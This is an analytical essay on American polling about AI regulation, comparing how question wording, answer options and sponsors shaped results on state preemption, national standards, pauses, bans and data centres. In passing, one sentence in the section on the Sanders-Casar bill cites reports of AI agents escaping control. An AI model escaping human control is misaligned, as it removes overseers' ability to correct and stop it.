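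Senators were drafting their own bill, which would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In November, Democrats won control of both chambers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the result could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Any bill must also survive Trump's veto, Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

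In little more than a year, "preemption" has meant blocking nearly all state AI laws for ten years with nothing in their place, blocking laws on AI development for three years, and replacing only the rules on catastrophic risk. Most of the polls date from 2025 and don't measure opinion on the FRONTIER Act.

### A national policy or fifty state ones

TechNet, an association of technology executives that wants a single national AI policy, paid the polling firm Morning Consult to survey 2,065 registered voters online on 3–4 June 2025. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) lists all the questions in order. The central question asked which of two options voters would prefer, "even if neither is exactly right". The options were "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies around artificial intelligence".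 Seventy-one percent chose the national policy and 29% chose the states.

Respondents couldn't answer "not sure". Most of the survey's other questions about state and national AI laws offered "don't know", and between 14% and 22% of respondents chose it. Respondents also couldn't choose federal rules that leave room for state ones, which is how American law treats the minimum wage and much else. Neither option mentioned that Congress would block anything. The state option described fifty governments all issuing mandates, which makes it sound exhausting, though some states would pass many AI laws and others few or none.

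Respondents had already seen TechNet's argument when they made this choice. Morning Consult had asked them how concerning it was that adversaries like China could be winning the AI race, and whether a single national standard was important "so that America can set standards for the rest of the world". On the second question, 63% agreed, 16% disagreed and 22% had no opinion. Even the 71% therefore doesn't measure what voters thought before they saw that argument.

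Nine more items followed. Most gave a reason to dislike state laws, such as that they would make it harder to beat China or for small companies to keep up. Six of the nine began by saying that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills that year. Only one sentence, in an item about startups, presented the case for the states, saying that "others say" federal regulation is too slow and states should lead. The pollster then told respondents that people sometimes change their minds during a survey and asked the original question again, "after learning more". This time 76% chose the national policy.

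TechNet repeated the exercise with 1,978 registered voters on 22–24 November, while Scalise was trying to revive preemption. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) included more questions than before between the two times it asked about the national policy, including new ones on national security and foreign rivals. Support for the policy rose from 71% to 75%.

The rounded figures make the June rise look a little larger than it was. In June, 1,473 people chose the national policy the first time and 1,561 the second, a net gain of 88 people, or 4.3 percentage points. In November, the net gain was 82 people, or 4.1 points. These gains are small for a message test with a dozen items, nearly all from one side. America's New Majority Project got a 16-point shift against limits on AI in 2024 by warning voters about China. Perhaps TechNet's arguments were weaker, or perhaps the answer options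 had already persuaded most of the people who could be persuaded.

TechNet publicised the later figures. In its June press release, TechNet (2025) reported that 76% preferred a national policy "after hearing about options for regulating AI development", without mentioning the earlier 71%. The word "options" makes what respondents heard sound more neutral than it was. The November summary omits that qualification and reports only that 75% "want a single national AI development policy". This omission matters more than the extra 4 or 5 points, because a reader would take the 75% for the public's ordinary opinion.

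The summaries also strengthened some of the statements people agreed with. In June, TechNet reported that 69% thought a patchwork of state laws "would entrench big AI developers", but they had only agreed that keeping up with 50 changing sets of laws would make it harder for smaller companies to develop AI. Similarly, a statement that state authorities "may not have" the knowledge to find security weaknesses was summarized as saying that they "do not have" it.

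The November survey tested two wordings of one statement. About half the sample was asked whether "individual states" should not be able to control AI development for the rest of the country, and the other half was asked the same about "large states like California or Texas". Disagreement was 17% with the first wording and 23% with the second, a larger difference than chance would easily explain. Agreement was 64% and 60%. If anything, naming California and Texas made a few more people willing to defend the states, though TechNet may have expected the names to alarm them.

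Before the final question, respondents had also read that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents", and 70 percent agreed with this in both surveys. Many of those who then chose the national policy probably pictured one that left states a substantial role, unlike the ten-year proposal in Congress that June.

### Asking about the block itself

On 18 June 2025, YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported or opposed "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". Eighteen percent supported it, 55% opposed it and 27% were not sure. Strong opposition was the most common answer, at 36%. People aged 18 to 34 opposed it by more than seven to one.

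The question is short and includes no arguments. But "block" is a harsh word, much as "forbid" was in the experiments of the 1940s, and respondents weren't told why anyone would want such a law or whether federal rules might follow. The description fits the House's version. By then, the Senate's version let states regulate if they gave up federal money, which respondents might have seen as milder or as blackmail.

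The Institute for Family Studies writes that Americans were unaware of the provision when the House passed it. Four weeks later, 73% of voters took a side on it. Some had presumably read about it by then, but many must have been reacting to the wording of the question, as TechNet's respondents were.

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group then leading a coalition of 77 organisations against the provision, had already commissioned a poll of 1,022 voters from the firm Echelon Insights. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% opposed putting the ten-year block in the budget bill. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%, although their party's leaders had written the bill.

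The more dramatic figures in that poll deserve less weight. Eighty-one percent agreed that AI brings risks and that, with the technology moving so fast, it would be wrong to make states "sit on the sidelines for a full decade". Few people would disagree with that statement, and acquiescence would raise the total. Seventy percent thought Congress shouldn't prohibit state AI laws because doing so could roll back protections for children. This wording, like the first, included a reason for the answer. Common Sense Media's most useful finding is that 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI.

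Trust in the states may be part of the reason. In the same poll, according to the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, 53% of likely voters trusted state and local leaders more than "politicians in Congress" to regulate AI appropriately. The question compared leaders with politicians, so some of the 53% may have been expressing an opinion about Congress rather than AI.

### The effect of removing "not sure"

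The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, asked 1,330 adults whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI. The survey had no client, used a probability panel, and ran from 17 February to 20 March 2026. The centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose state governments, and 33% were not sure.

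If Annenberg had excluded people who were unsure, the federal share would have been 52 ÷ (52 + 15), or 78%, against 22% for the states. That is very close to TechNet's 76–24, so the two polls roughly agree on which level of government people with a view prefer. But although the federal government leads by more than three to one among those people, only about half of all adults favor it. With a margin of error of 3.5 points, the true share could be slightly below half.

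This calculation assumes that unsure respondents would split like everyone else if they had to choose, but they might not. To turn Annenberg's result into TechNet's first one, 71–29, the 33% who were unsure would have to divide into 19 points for the federal government and 14 for the states. So without a "don't know" option, a mild lean towards the federal government among the unsure, 58% to 42%, could have been enough to produce TechNet's large majority.

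Leaving out unsure respondents also affects claims about political parties. In Annenberg's survey, 57% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans wanted federal leadership. Without the unsure, those figures would be 79% and 76%, so a sponsor could report overwhelming support in both parties even though fewer than half of Republicans wanted federal leadership.

Opponents of preemption get the same benefit. When the Institute for Family Studies polled voters again in November 2025, 43% of Trump voters opposed preemption, 25% supported it and 32% were unsure. In the highlights on the same page, the institute claimed majorities against preemption "across parties". That holds for Trump voters only if the unsure are left out, which raises opposition to 63%.

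TechNet and the Institute for Family Studies asked about different things, though, and removing "not sure" can't explain why they found opposite majorities. Even if all 27% who were unsure in the June poll on blocking state laws had chosen to support it, support would have risen from 18% to only 45%, still 10 points behind the opposition.

### Four polls in one week

The polls from late November 2025 are the easiest to compare because opinion had almost no time to change between them. The Institute for Family Studies published its second result on 21 November. TechNet's interviews began the next day, Demand Progress surveyed voters on 24–25 November, and YouGov asked 14,928 adults a single question on 26 November.

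YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states* (2025), which no client commissioned, asked about the federal government "blocking states from passing their own laws regulating AI". The five answers got 14%, 20%, 17%, 19% and 30%. Assuming they run in the usual order, from strong support to strong opposition and then "not sure", 34% supported blocking the states, 36% opposed it and 30% were unsure. If opposition came first, the totals for support and opposition would swap but still be nearly equal.

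In the Institute for Family Studies' poll that month, which YouGov also conducted, 19% were in favour, 57% were against and 24% were unsure. Both questions used the word "block" and allowed "not sure" as an answer. But the Institute asked about Congress using "a military spending bill" to block state regulation of AI. That wording gives people a reason to object that has nothing to do with AI, since plenty of voters dislike unrelated measures in a military bill.

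The mention of a military bill may not explain the gap, because the Institute's June question didn't include it and got nearly the same result, 18% to 55%. The June question did mention ten years, which could have put people off just as much. Perhaps any unattractive detail lowers support, and YouGov got 34% to 36% because its question had none.

The samples also differed, since the Institute polled voters and YouGov polled all adults, but that can't explain the whole gap between their results. About six in ten adults voted in 2024. If those voters held the views the Institute found, the other four in ten would have had to support blocking the states by about 56% to 5% to produce YouGov's figures. Such lopsided support among non-voters is hard to believe. The position of the Institute's question in a longer survey could also have mattered. Nobody has run the split ballot that would separate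 these causes.

Demand Progress, an advocacy group that was fighting preemption, asked 2,257 likely voters about a bill in Congress "that would prevent states from passing their own laws" on AI. In its *National AI Toplines* (2025), 35% said states should not be allowed to make such laws, 52% said they should, and 12% were unsure. Support for blocking state laws is nearly the same as in YouGov's poll, but opposition is 16 points higher and the unsure share is 18 points lower. Respondents had already answered questions about whether they trusted technology companies to prioritise safety (70% didn't) and whether those companies had too much influence over AI policy (78% thought so). Those questions could easily have moved undecided people towards the states' side, and likely voters may be readier to take a side anyway.

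A later question in the same survey was about including preemption in the military bill. It presented the Democrats' objection to attaching "unrelated and unpopular provisions" and the Republicans' argument that AI progress is essential for national security. Forty-eight percent thought preemption should not be in the bill, and 30% thought Congress shouldn't block a policy that could increase innovation. Mentioning the military bill clearly didn't increase opposition sharply here, though the Republican argument may have offset its effect.

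The table shows each result as a percentage, with and without unsure respondents. "Federal side" means choosing a national policy, federal leadership or a block on state laws, depending on the question.

| Poll | What people judged | Federal side | State side | Not sure | Without the unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, June 2025, first answer | National policy or 50 state policies | 71 | 29 | Not offered | 71–29 |
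| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | Which level should lead | 52 | 15 | 33 | 78–22 |
| YouGov, November 2025 | Blocking state laws | 34 | 36 | 30 | 49–51 |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | A bill preventing state laws | 35 | 52 | 12 | 40–60 |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Blocking state laws for ten years | 18 | 55 | 27 | 25–75 |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Blocking them through a military bill | 19 | 57 | 24 | 25–75 |

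The federal side wins when pollsters ask who should make the rules, but it loses or roughly ties when they ask whether to stop the states from making any. YouGov's result is a reason to doubt either camp when it describes public opinion as overwhelming. YouGov had the largest sample, asked a plain question and had no client, and it found no majority for any answer.

### Wanting a national standard and state laws too

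If TechNet's and the Institute for Family Studies' June samples both represented American voters, at least 26% of voters would have both preferred a national policy to 50 state ones and opposed blocking state AI laws for ten years. That is the minimum overlap between the two majorities, 71% and 55%, which add up to 126%.

The two answers are consistent. Suppose a voter wants Congress to set minimum safety rules for AI and wants California to be free to add its own. This voter would probably choose one national policy over fifty separate ones, since the national policy at least provides the minimum. The same voter would say no to blocking state laws for ten years, because the proposal removed the state rules without creating any federal ones. Someone who wants only federal rules could also have given both answers in 2025, on the grounds that Congress should pass its rules first.

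Demand Progress asked respondents to choose between a "single national standard" that states could not add to and a "minimum federal standard" that they could. Respondents preferred the minimum standard by 53% to 34%. Democrats preferred it by 61% to 24% and independents by 60% to 30%, but Republicans preferred the single standard by 46% to 38%. Because both options included a national standard, a summary like TechNet's could have reported that 87% of respondents chose one.

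The last question included the argument that blocking state laws would make sense if Congress also required major AI companies to be transparent. Fifty-six percent thought states should still be able to set additional rules, while 31% thought a federal standard would make it sensible to stop them. This suggests that the trade at the centre of the 2026 bills, federal rules in exchange for blocking state ones, wasn't popular in November 2025.

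These results need about as much caution as TechNet's. They came at the end of a survey that had repeatedly described preemption as a Republican plan and included several questions about whether Democrats should resist it. The number of respondents also fell, from 2,257 at the start to 1,468 on the last question. If the people who quit were less interested in AI or more tired of hearing about Republicans, the results would overstate support for state regulation. But support for keeping states out was 35% early in the survey and 34% on the question about floors and ceilings, so the material in between doesn't seem to have changed opinion much.

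Demand Progress made a plainer mistake when it publicised the poll. Its *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet* reports that 70% of Democratic voters and 79% of independent voters wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to oppose preemption. But the pollster put that question only to self-identified Democrats. The "independents" must have been people in that group whom the pollster classed as independents on some other basis, perhaps their voter registration. The survey contains no evidence of what other independents wanted Democratic leaders to do. The question also introduced the bill as one proposed mainly by Donald Trump and some Republicans, a fairly strong cue for Democrats to oppose it.

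Common Sense Media, a different pollster, found a similar pattern, with 73% wanting both federal and state governments to regulate. Annenberg's result is also consistent with this, because a government can "take the lead" without being the only regulator. Most Americans with a view seem to want federal rules, and more of them seem to support than oppose letting states add their own. It is much less certain how many would give up state rules to get federal ones, since the only direct test comes from a group that was campaigning against that trade.

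### Polls on the 2026 proposals

The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, polled the home districts of Obernolte and Trahan in May 2026 and published the results on 4 June, the day their draft appeared. According to *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), 56% of 866 likely voters in Obernolte's district opposed efforts to weaken California's laws on catastrophic AI risk. In Trahan's district, 63% of 637 likely voters opposed weakening such laws. Opposition to weakening chatbot laws was 58% in Obernolte's district and 71% in Trahan's.

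These results depend heavily on the word "weaken". Obernolte and Trahan would say they were replacing state rules with a national standard, and someone who opposes weakening a safety law might welcome a stronger one from Congress. If the pollster had asked about "a single, clear national standard", Trahan's phrase for the later bill, the majorities could well have gone the other way.

The chatbot figures also depend on a legal argument. The draft would have blocked state laws on developing AI models, but not laws on using them. The Tech Oversight Project feared that companies would claim chatbot safety laws regulate development and are therefore blocked. That is a reasonable worry about a loosely written bill, but respondents who opposed weakening chatbot laws weren't necessarily opposing anything the draft's sponsors intended. And since the FRONTIER Act leaves child safety and consumer protection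 to the states, the chatbot results are weak evidence of how people view it.

A more careful survey came from the Institute for Family Studies in January. Toscano and Stone polled almost 6,200 Americans, in a national sample and in larger samples from six states, and tried to word every question neutrally. As evidence that they succeeded, they cite respondents who complained that the survey was biased in favour of AI. This isn't very strong evidence, because people who write angry comments about AI would probably think even a neutral survey favoured it.

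In the national sample, 62% wanted states to be free to make rules on how businesses and households use AI. The Institute presents this as part of the case against preemption, and it is evidence against the ten-year version. But the Obernolte-Trahan draft, published five months later, would have left states free to regulate use, so a voter could agree with the statement and still support the draft.

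Toscano and Stone also ran a randomised experiment. Each person read about one Democratic or Republican candidate for Congress who held one of three positions, including support for laws limiting state AI regulation. People then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Toscano and Stone warn readers to take such reports "with a grain of salt", but random assignment allows a fair comparison between the positions.

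Nationally, Republican-leaning voters were fairly neutral about candidates who supported preemption. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, they had a very negative view of Republican candidates who supported it. In the states where he did worst, they favoured such candidates. One plausible reason is that a Republican in California expects state AI laws to come from Democrats and would be glad to see Congress block them, while a Republican in Louisiana trusts the state legislature more than Washington.

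That pattern doesn't support the report's broader claim that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners for elected officials", because Republicans in Democratic states rewarded this one. It also suggests something the national polls couldn't detect, that some voters' answers about whether Congress should block state laws depend partly on which party runs their own state. Those answers could change after the next election even if the voters' views on AI don't.

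## A ban, required safeguards or no rules

The dispute over state laws is about who should write the rules for AI. Other polls measure how strict people want those rules to be, and some include the option of making more powerful AI illegal. The AI Policy Institute offered that option twice in its June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. Sixty-three percent chose the ban in one question, but only 21% did in the next. The institute changed the alternative to the ban between the two questions but described the ban itself in nearly the same way.

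### Three policies, two at a time

AIPI surveyed people from opt-in online panels on 10–11 June and gave less weight to those who failed its attention checks. It described three policies and asked people to choose between two at a time or answer "not sure".

Under "no regulation", developers would face no new rules, and users would bear all the responsibility for anything illegal they did with AI. Under "regulatory guardrails", developers would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop people from making biological weapons and the models from evading human control. The "ban" would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than existing ones, until more research had proved that they would be safe.

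| Pair | Result (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | Guardrails 78, no regulation 8 | 14 |
| Ban or no regulation | Ban 63, no regulation 17 | 19 |
| Guardrails or ban | Guardrails 66, ban 21 | 13 |

In one poll, voters preferred banning more powerful AI to leaving it unregulated by nearly four to one, but preferred something milder to a ban by three to one. A campaigner for a ban could truthfully cite the first result, and an AI company the second. Both results are from the same day, and AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which breaks the answers down by party, age and other traits, shows that all 1,007 respondents answered both questions.

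In the first of these questions, 63% chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over guardrails in the second. At least 42% of the sample therefore chose the ban the first time and not the second, so at least two thirds of the people who initially picked it dropped it when guardrails were an option. AIPI concludes in its report on the survey that support for the ban looks more like "a refusal of the unregulated alternative" than a call for prohibition, and these figures are evidence for that reading.

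The two results can be compared because "ban" meant the same thing in both pairs. One version required research to show that "these systems" would be safe and the other that "these more powerful models" would be, a difference unlikely to have changed anyone's answer. AIPI's report is less consistent than its questionnaire, calling the policy an "outright ban" in its summary table and "explicitly temporary" a few pages later. Someone who read only the table might think that voters rejected a permanent ban, or that 63% preferred a permanent ban to no rules, but the ban was temporary in both questions.

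The report also states that these questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". The three descriptions contain no arguments against any policy, so perhaps AIPI means that each policy served as the counterargument to the one it was paired with. Only the description of guardrails states a benefit, preventing biological weapons and runaway AI, although the ban's safety condition implies one. Respondents had also spent much of the survey reading about cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control before they reached these pairs. All of this probably helped both the guardrails and the ban against no regulation, but its effect on the choice between guardrails and the ban is less clear.

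Which groups are most likely to favor a ban also depends on the alternative offered, and much of the apparent disagreement about banning AI is about how bad it would be to have no rules. When the alternative was no regulation, 74% of voters aged 65 and over chose the ban, compared with 64% of those under 35. When the alternative was guardrails, the figures were 21% and 24%. Voters with and without a college degree were equally likely to choose the ban over no regulation, at 63% each, but 25% of those without a degree chose it over guardrails, compared with 13% of graduates. Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to choose the ban over no regulation and 8 points more likely to choose it over guardrails.

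### The option that beats the others

A Condorcet winner is the option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes. In AIPI's survey, that option is guardrails, which beat no regulation by 78 to 8 and the ban by 66 to 21. Guardrails would still have won both contests if every unsure respondent had chosen the other option. The ban comes second, since it beat no regulation.

A Condorcet winner need not exist. Suppose there are three voters. The first ranks the policies guardrails, ban, no regulation. The second ranks them ban, no regulation, guardrails, perhaps because weak rules would give people a false sense of security. The third, who dislikes rules but dislikes bans more, ranks them no regulation, guardrails, ban. Guardrails then beat the ban by two votes to one, the ban beats no regulation by two to one, and no regulation beats guardrails by two to one. In a majority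 cycle like this, no policy beats both of the others. AIPI's results contain no cycle. Given the other two results, there would be a cycle only if guardrails had lost to no regulation, and they won by 70 points.

The American political scientist William Riker argued in the 1980s that whoever chooses the alternatives in a vote can shape the outcome without changing anybody's mind. Cycles give that person the most power. With the three voters above, someone who wants no regulation can first hold a vote between guardrails and the ban, which guardrails win, and then one between guardrails and no regulation, which no regulation wins. Riker's critics have replied that cycles are rare in real politics. But even without a cycle, someone who dislikes the Condorcet winner can change the result by keeping it off the ballot. A pollster can do this by not listing the option, though it can take years of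 procedural skill in a legislature.

The AIPI numbers also show a limit to how much a pollster can change the result by choosing which two policies to compare. The ban beats no regulation but loses to guardrails, and no regulation loses to both. So a pollster can make the ban win by leaving out guardrails, but to make no regulation win, they would have to describe the policies differently or poll different voters.

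"No regulation", as AIPI described it, is more extreme than the law in 2026. California already had its own law on frontier models, and American developers had some responsibility for what their models did. If Congress voted on a ban, the alternative would be the existing mixture of state laws, lawsuits and voluntary commitments. Some of the 63% might have preferred that mixture to a ban, but AIPI didn't offer it as an option.

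### The sponsor's policy in the middle

AIPI campaigns for the policy that won, and it wrote the descriptions of that policy and both rivals. This doesn't make the result wrong, and AIPI published all three pairs, which a group trying to hide the popularity of a ban or of safeguards wouldn't have done. But "guardrails" sounds reassuring, hardly anyone wants AI to help make biological weapons, and the word "ban" probably puts some people off, as "forbid" did in Rugg's experiment. An opponent of regulation might have called AIPI's policy "government control of AI development", and a supporter of a ban might have called the ban "proof of safety first".

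The middle option was also stricter in an earlier AIPI poll, which offered voters four approaches, ranging from pausing the technology as a whole to letting companies develop it freely. Eighty percent chose mandatory safety measures, under which a company could release a new model only after a government oversight board had certified that it properly accounted for extreme risks. This licensing system is much closer to a ban than the June 2026 guardrails, whose wording included no board or certificate. Both polls support the statement that voters prefer "required safeguards", but they don't show whether voters would prefer a licensing system to ordinary safety rules, because neither poll asked voters to choose between them.

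The strongest evidence that safeguards are popular comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll, which has no policy to promote. In September 2026, it found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The question included that drawback and did not mention bioweapons.

### What people compare a pause with

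Most pollsters describe one proposal and ask whether people support it, rather than asking them to choose between policies. Since 2025, several have asked about a pause or ban on advanced AI in this way, and their proposals differ more than the headlines suggest.

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults that the polling firm ran for itself in summer 2025. That autumn, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter, published the results as Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), 1,004 likely voters rated a list of principles in February 2026.

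Two more polls followed in September. The progressive firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, the news site Common Dreams reported. Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

| Poll | What would stop | Until when | Result (%) |
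|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks" | Stronger regulations are in place | 67 in favour, 16 opposed |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Advanced AI, immediately | Safety is proven | Just under two thirds in favour |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Superintelligence, which the question didn't define | Scientists broadly agree it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | 69 agree, 9 disagree |
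| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Advanced AI, and superintelligence | Federal rules are in place for advanced AI, never for superintelligence | 68 in favour, 25 opposed |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | No condition | 58 opposed to companies building it |

Verasight found 67% in favour of a pause, 16% opposed and 17% not sure. When AIPI asked people to choose between a temporary ban and no regulation, the split was 63%, 17% and 19%. The dates, samples and wordings differ, so the similarity could be a coincidence. A natural explanation, though, is that people deciding whether to support a pause have to consider what would happen without one and, unless the question suggests otherwise, assume that companies would carry on as they please. A support-or-oppose question may therefore work much like a choice between a pause and no rules, even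 though it doesn't mention the second option. If so, many of Verasight's 67% would have chosen required safeguards if the firm had offered them.

Verasight's wording makes this even more likely. Its pause would last only "until stronger regulations are in place", so someone who wants safeguards could see the pause as a way to get them. The question also began by saying "some experts" had proposed the idea, and gave no reason to oppose it. A similar YouGov question in 2023 got 69% support, but for a pause of only six months, whereas Verasight's could last for years if Congress couldn't agree on regulations.

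The condition for ending a pause affects how long it would last. A government could meet Verasight's condition by passing a law. Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey proposed a pause "until safety is proven", which might never happen because nobody has agreed what would count as proof. The two proposals nevertheless got almost the same support. Either people don't much mind how long a pause lasts, or they respond to the general idea and skim over the condition. A split ballot that varied only the condition would help to settle this.

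The Future of Life Institute's prohibition would keep superintelligence illegal until, among other conditions, it had strong public support, so anyone who believes in democratic control could agree without having a view on AI. The pollster asked whether people agreed or disagreed, which encourages them to agree whatever the statement says, and respondents had just read six pairs of longer statements for and against strict control of AI. Even so, 24% were not sure about the prohibition. On the next principle, that operators must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly, 14% were unsure and 83% agreed. The lower agreement with the prohibition suggests that people weren't simply agreeing with every principle.

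In AIPI's June survey, a few questions before the three pairs, 82% of respondents agreed that AI companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over them, and 8% disagreed. AIPI's ban is fairly similar, since it would forbid more powerful systems until research proved them safe, but 21% chose it over guardrails. At least 48% of respondents must have agreed with the statement and then preferred guardrails to the ban.

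Those people didn't necessarily contradict themselves. "Smarter than humans" may sound further off than "more powerful than those currently in existence", and the guardrails were also supposed to keep AI under human control. But a campaign that quoted the 82% as support for a ban would be relying on a statement that didn't mention making anything illegal and wasn't presented alongside an alternative.

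### Supporting a pause and slow development at once

In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until safety was proven, and nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The two figures add up to well over 100%, so more than a third of adults must have supported both, even though a pause would seem to rule out slow development.

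They could do so because Bryson Gillette asked them to rate each approach separately. Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Among respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, heavy regulation drew the most support, yet 52% also supported unrestricted development. The group was probably small, so the exact figure means little, but such overlap is why separate ratings don't show which policy people would choose if only one could become law. In the whole sample, a majority supported a pause, but regulating AI like medicines and regulating it like software also drew more support than the pause did, so it ranked fourth at best.

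The survey also asked people to pick one position. It first described two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" could pursue complex goals independently and perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance in virtually all intellectual tasks. People read that supporters expected enormous benefits from superhuman AI and that critics warned of extreme risks, and rated reasons for and against building it. Sixty-seven percent thought solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to build it, and 66% thought the danger of AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to.

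Sixty-four percent then took a position that Bryson Gillette calls "not bought in" on superhuman AI, compared with 56% on expert-level AI. The label covers people who thought nobody should ever build it and people who thought developers should build it once they had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, the first group was 30% of adults, which leaves about 34% for the second. A headline that 64% opposed superhuman AI would be defensible, and so would one that only 30% wanted to rule it out for good. Supporters of continued development were much rarer, at 16% for superhuman AI and 17% for expert-level AI. (The report's opening summary gives just under one in ten for expert-level AI, which doesn't match the later figure.)

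*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements. A Data for Progress poll on the bill found 68% in favour of the ban and pause together, including 63% of Republicans. The overall figure is more than twice the 30% who had wanted superhuman AI never to exist.

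Opinion may have hardened in the intervening year, which had brought many reports of AI agents escaping control. But the difference between the questions would produce a gap even if nobody had changed their mind. The 2025 survey let people say that superhuman AI should wait until it was safe. The Data for Progress poll combined two policies, so someone who liked the pause but thought "permanently" went too far had to accept or reject both. Opposition to the package was 25%, higher than in Verasight's poll, possibly because of the permanent ban, the mention of a particular bill, or a smaller "not sure" group.

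In the 2026 Bryson Gillette poll, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over it. The question set no condition about safety, so the 58% combines people who would never allow it with people who object to building it now. It could also include some who would trust a government laboratory more than a company. Opposing something isn't quite the same as wanting a law against it, so the figure is strong evidence of unease but weaker evidence of support for any bill.

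### Stopping and slowing down

Adding a milder option to a list can have the same effect as changing the alternative in a two-option question. In September 2026, Quinnipiac gave Americans four options for what AI companies should do about the pace of development. Although 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and the other 47% wanted them to slow down.

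Politico's poll that month, which didn't offer a slower pace, found 48% for a pause. It also gave a different reason for pausing, so the 18-point difference can't be attributed entirely to the list of options. Still, some of the extra support for a stop might come from people who would choose "slow down" if it were offered. If Quinnipiac had removed that option, "stop" would have needed a little over two fifths of the people who chose it to reach a majority. The rest could have moved to the faster options or declined to answer.

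CBS News summarised its September poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which fits Quinnipiac's result. Answers to a question about only the present pace can't show whether people want to slow development or stop it. In October, Ortutay and Sanders reported that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. The 64% includes people who want a ban, people who want more testing before each release, and presumably a fair number with no remedy in mind.

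Many people do seem to accept a pause as a second choice. If Congress failed to agree on safeguards, politicians who proposed a pause could reasonably cite AIPI's 63 to 17 result. But that result would not show that voters prefer a pause to a safeguards bill with a chance of passing.

### Data centres with and without rules

Some polls cover a more local issue, the construction of data centres, which are the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI. In 2026 polls, opposition to building them nearby ranges from 28% to about 70%.

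Part of that range reflects a real change in opinion over the year. In Politico's polling, opposition to data centres within three miles of people's homes rose from 28% in January to half by October. Wording is unlikely to explain the rise, because Politico repeated the same question. Two polls from different months of 2026 could therefore disagree about data centres even if they used the same questionnaire.

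The remaining polls differ in date and wording. In a survey that ran from 17 February to 20 March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% opposed to new data centres in their area and about one in five in favour, with around three in ten on neither side. Gallup found far more opposition two months later, with seven in ten opposed and 48% strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Gallup asked about an "AI data center", and the mention of AI may have put some people off. Opposition in Politico's January poll was lower than in either, although three miles is probably nearer than what most people mean by their area.

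The Economist and YouGov found 24% in favour of a new data centre in their community and 60% opposed, according to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*. In late August, YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* put opposition slightly higher. On 23 November, after the midterm elections, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gave a lower figure than either, though from a different pollster. Opposition was ahead in every poll here that gave figures for both sides, but its size is uncertain. In June, few respondents in CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* said they knew a lot about data centres, so people may not have known much about what they were opposing.

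AIPI's June survey is the best evidence on how the alternative offered affects these answers, because it repeated for data centres the design used in questions about AI itself. One option, worded identically each time, was to bar companies from building new data centres in the respondent's community. The other options allowed data centres, either with no AI-specific regulation or with AI guardrails.

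| Pair | Result (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No new data centres, or data centres without AI rules | No new ones 57, without rules 21 | 22 |
| No new data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | No new ones 38, with guardrails 47 | 15 |
| Data centres with AI guardrails, or without AI rules | With guardrails 73, without rules 6 | 20 |

Support for the local ban was 19 points lower when the alternative was guardrails instead of no rules. With no rules as the alternative, the result was 57 to 21, very close to the 60 to 24 that The Economist and YouGov found when they asked whether people supported or opposed a data centre. As with the pause, people asked only about a data centre may assume that it comes without rules.

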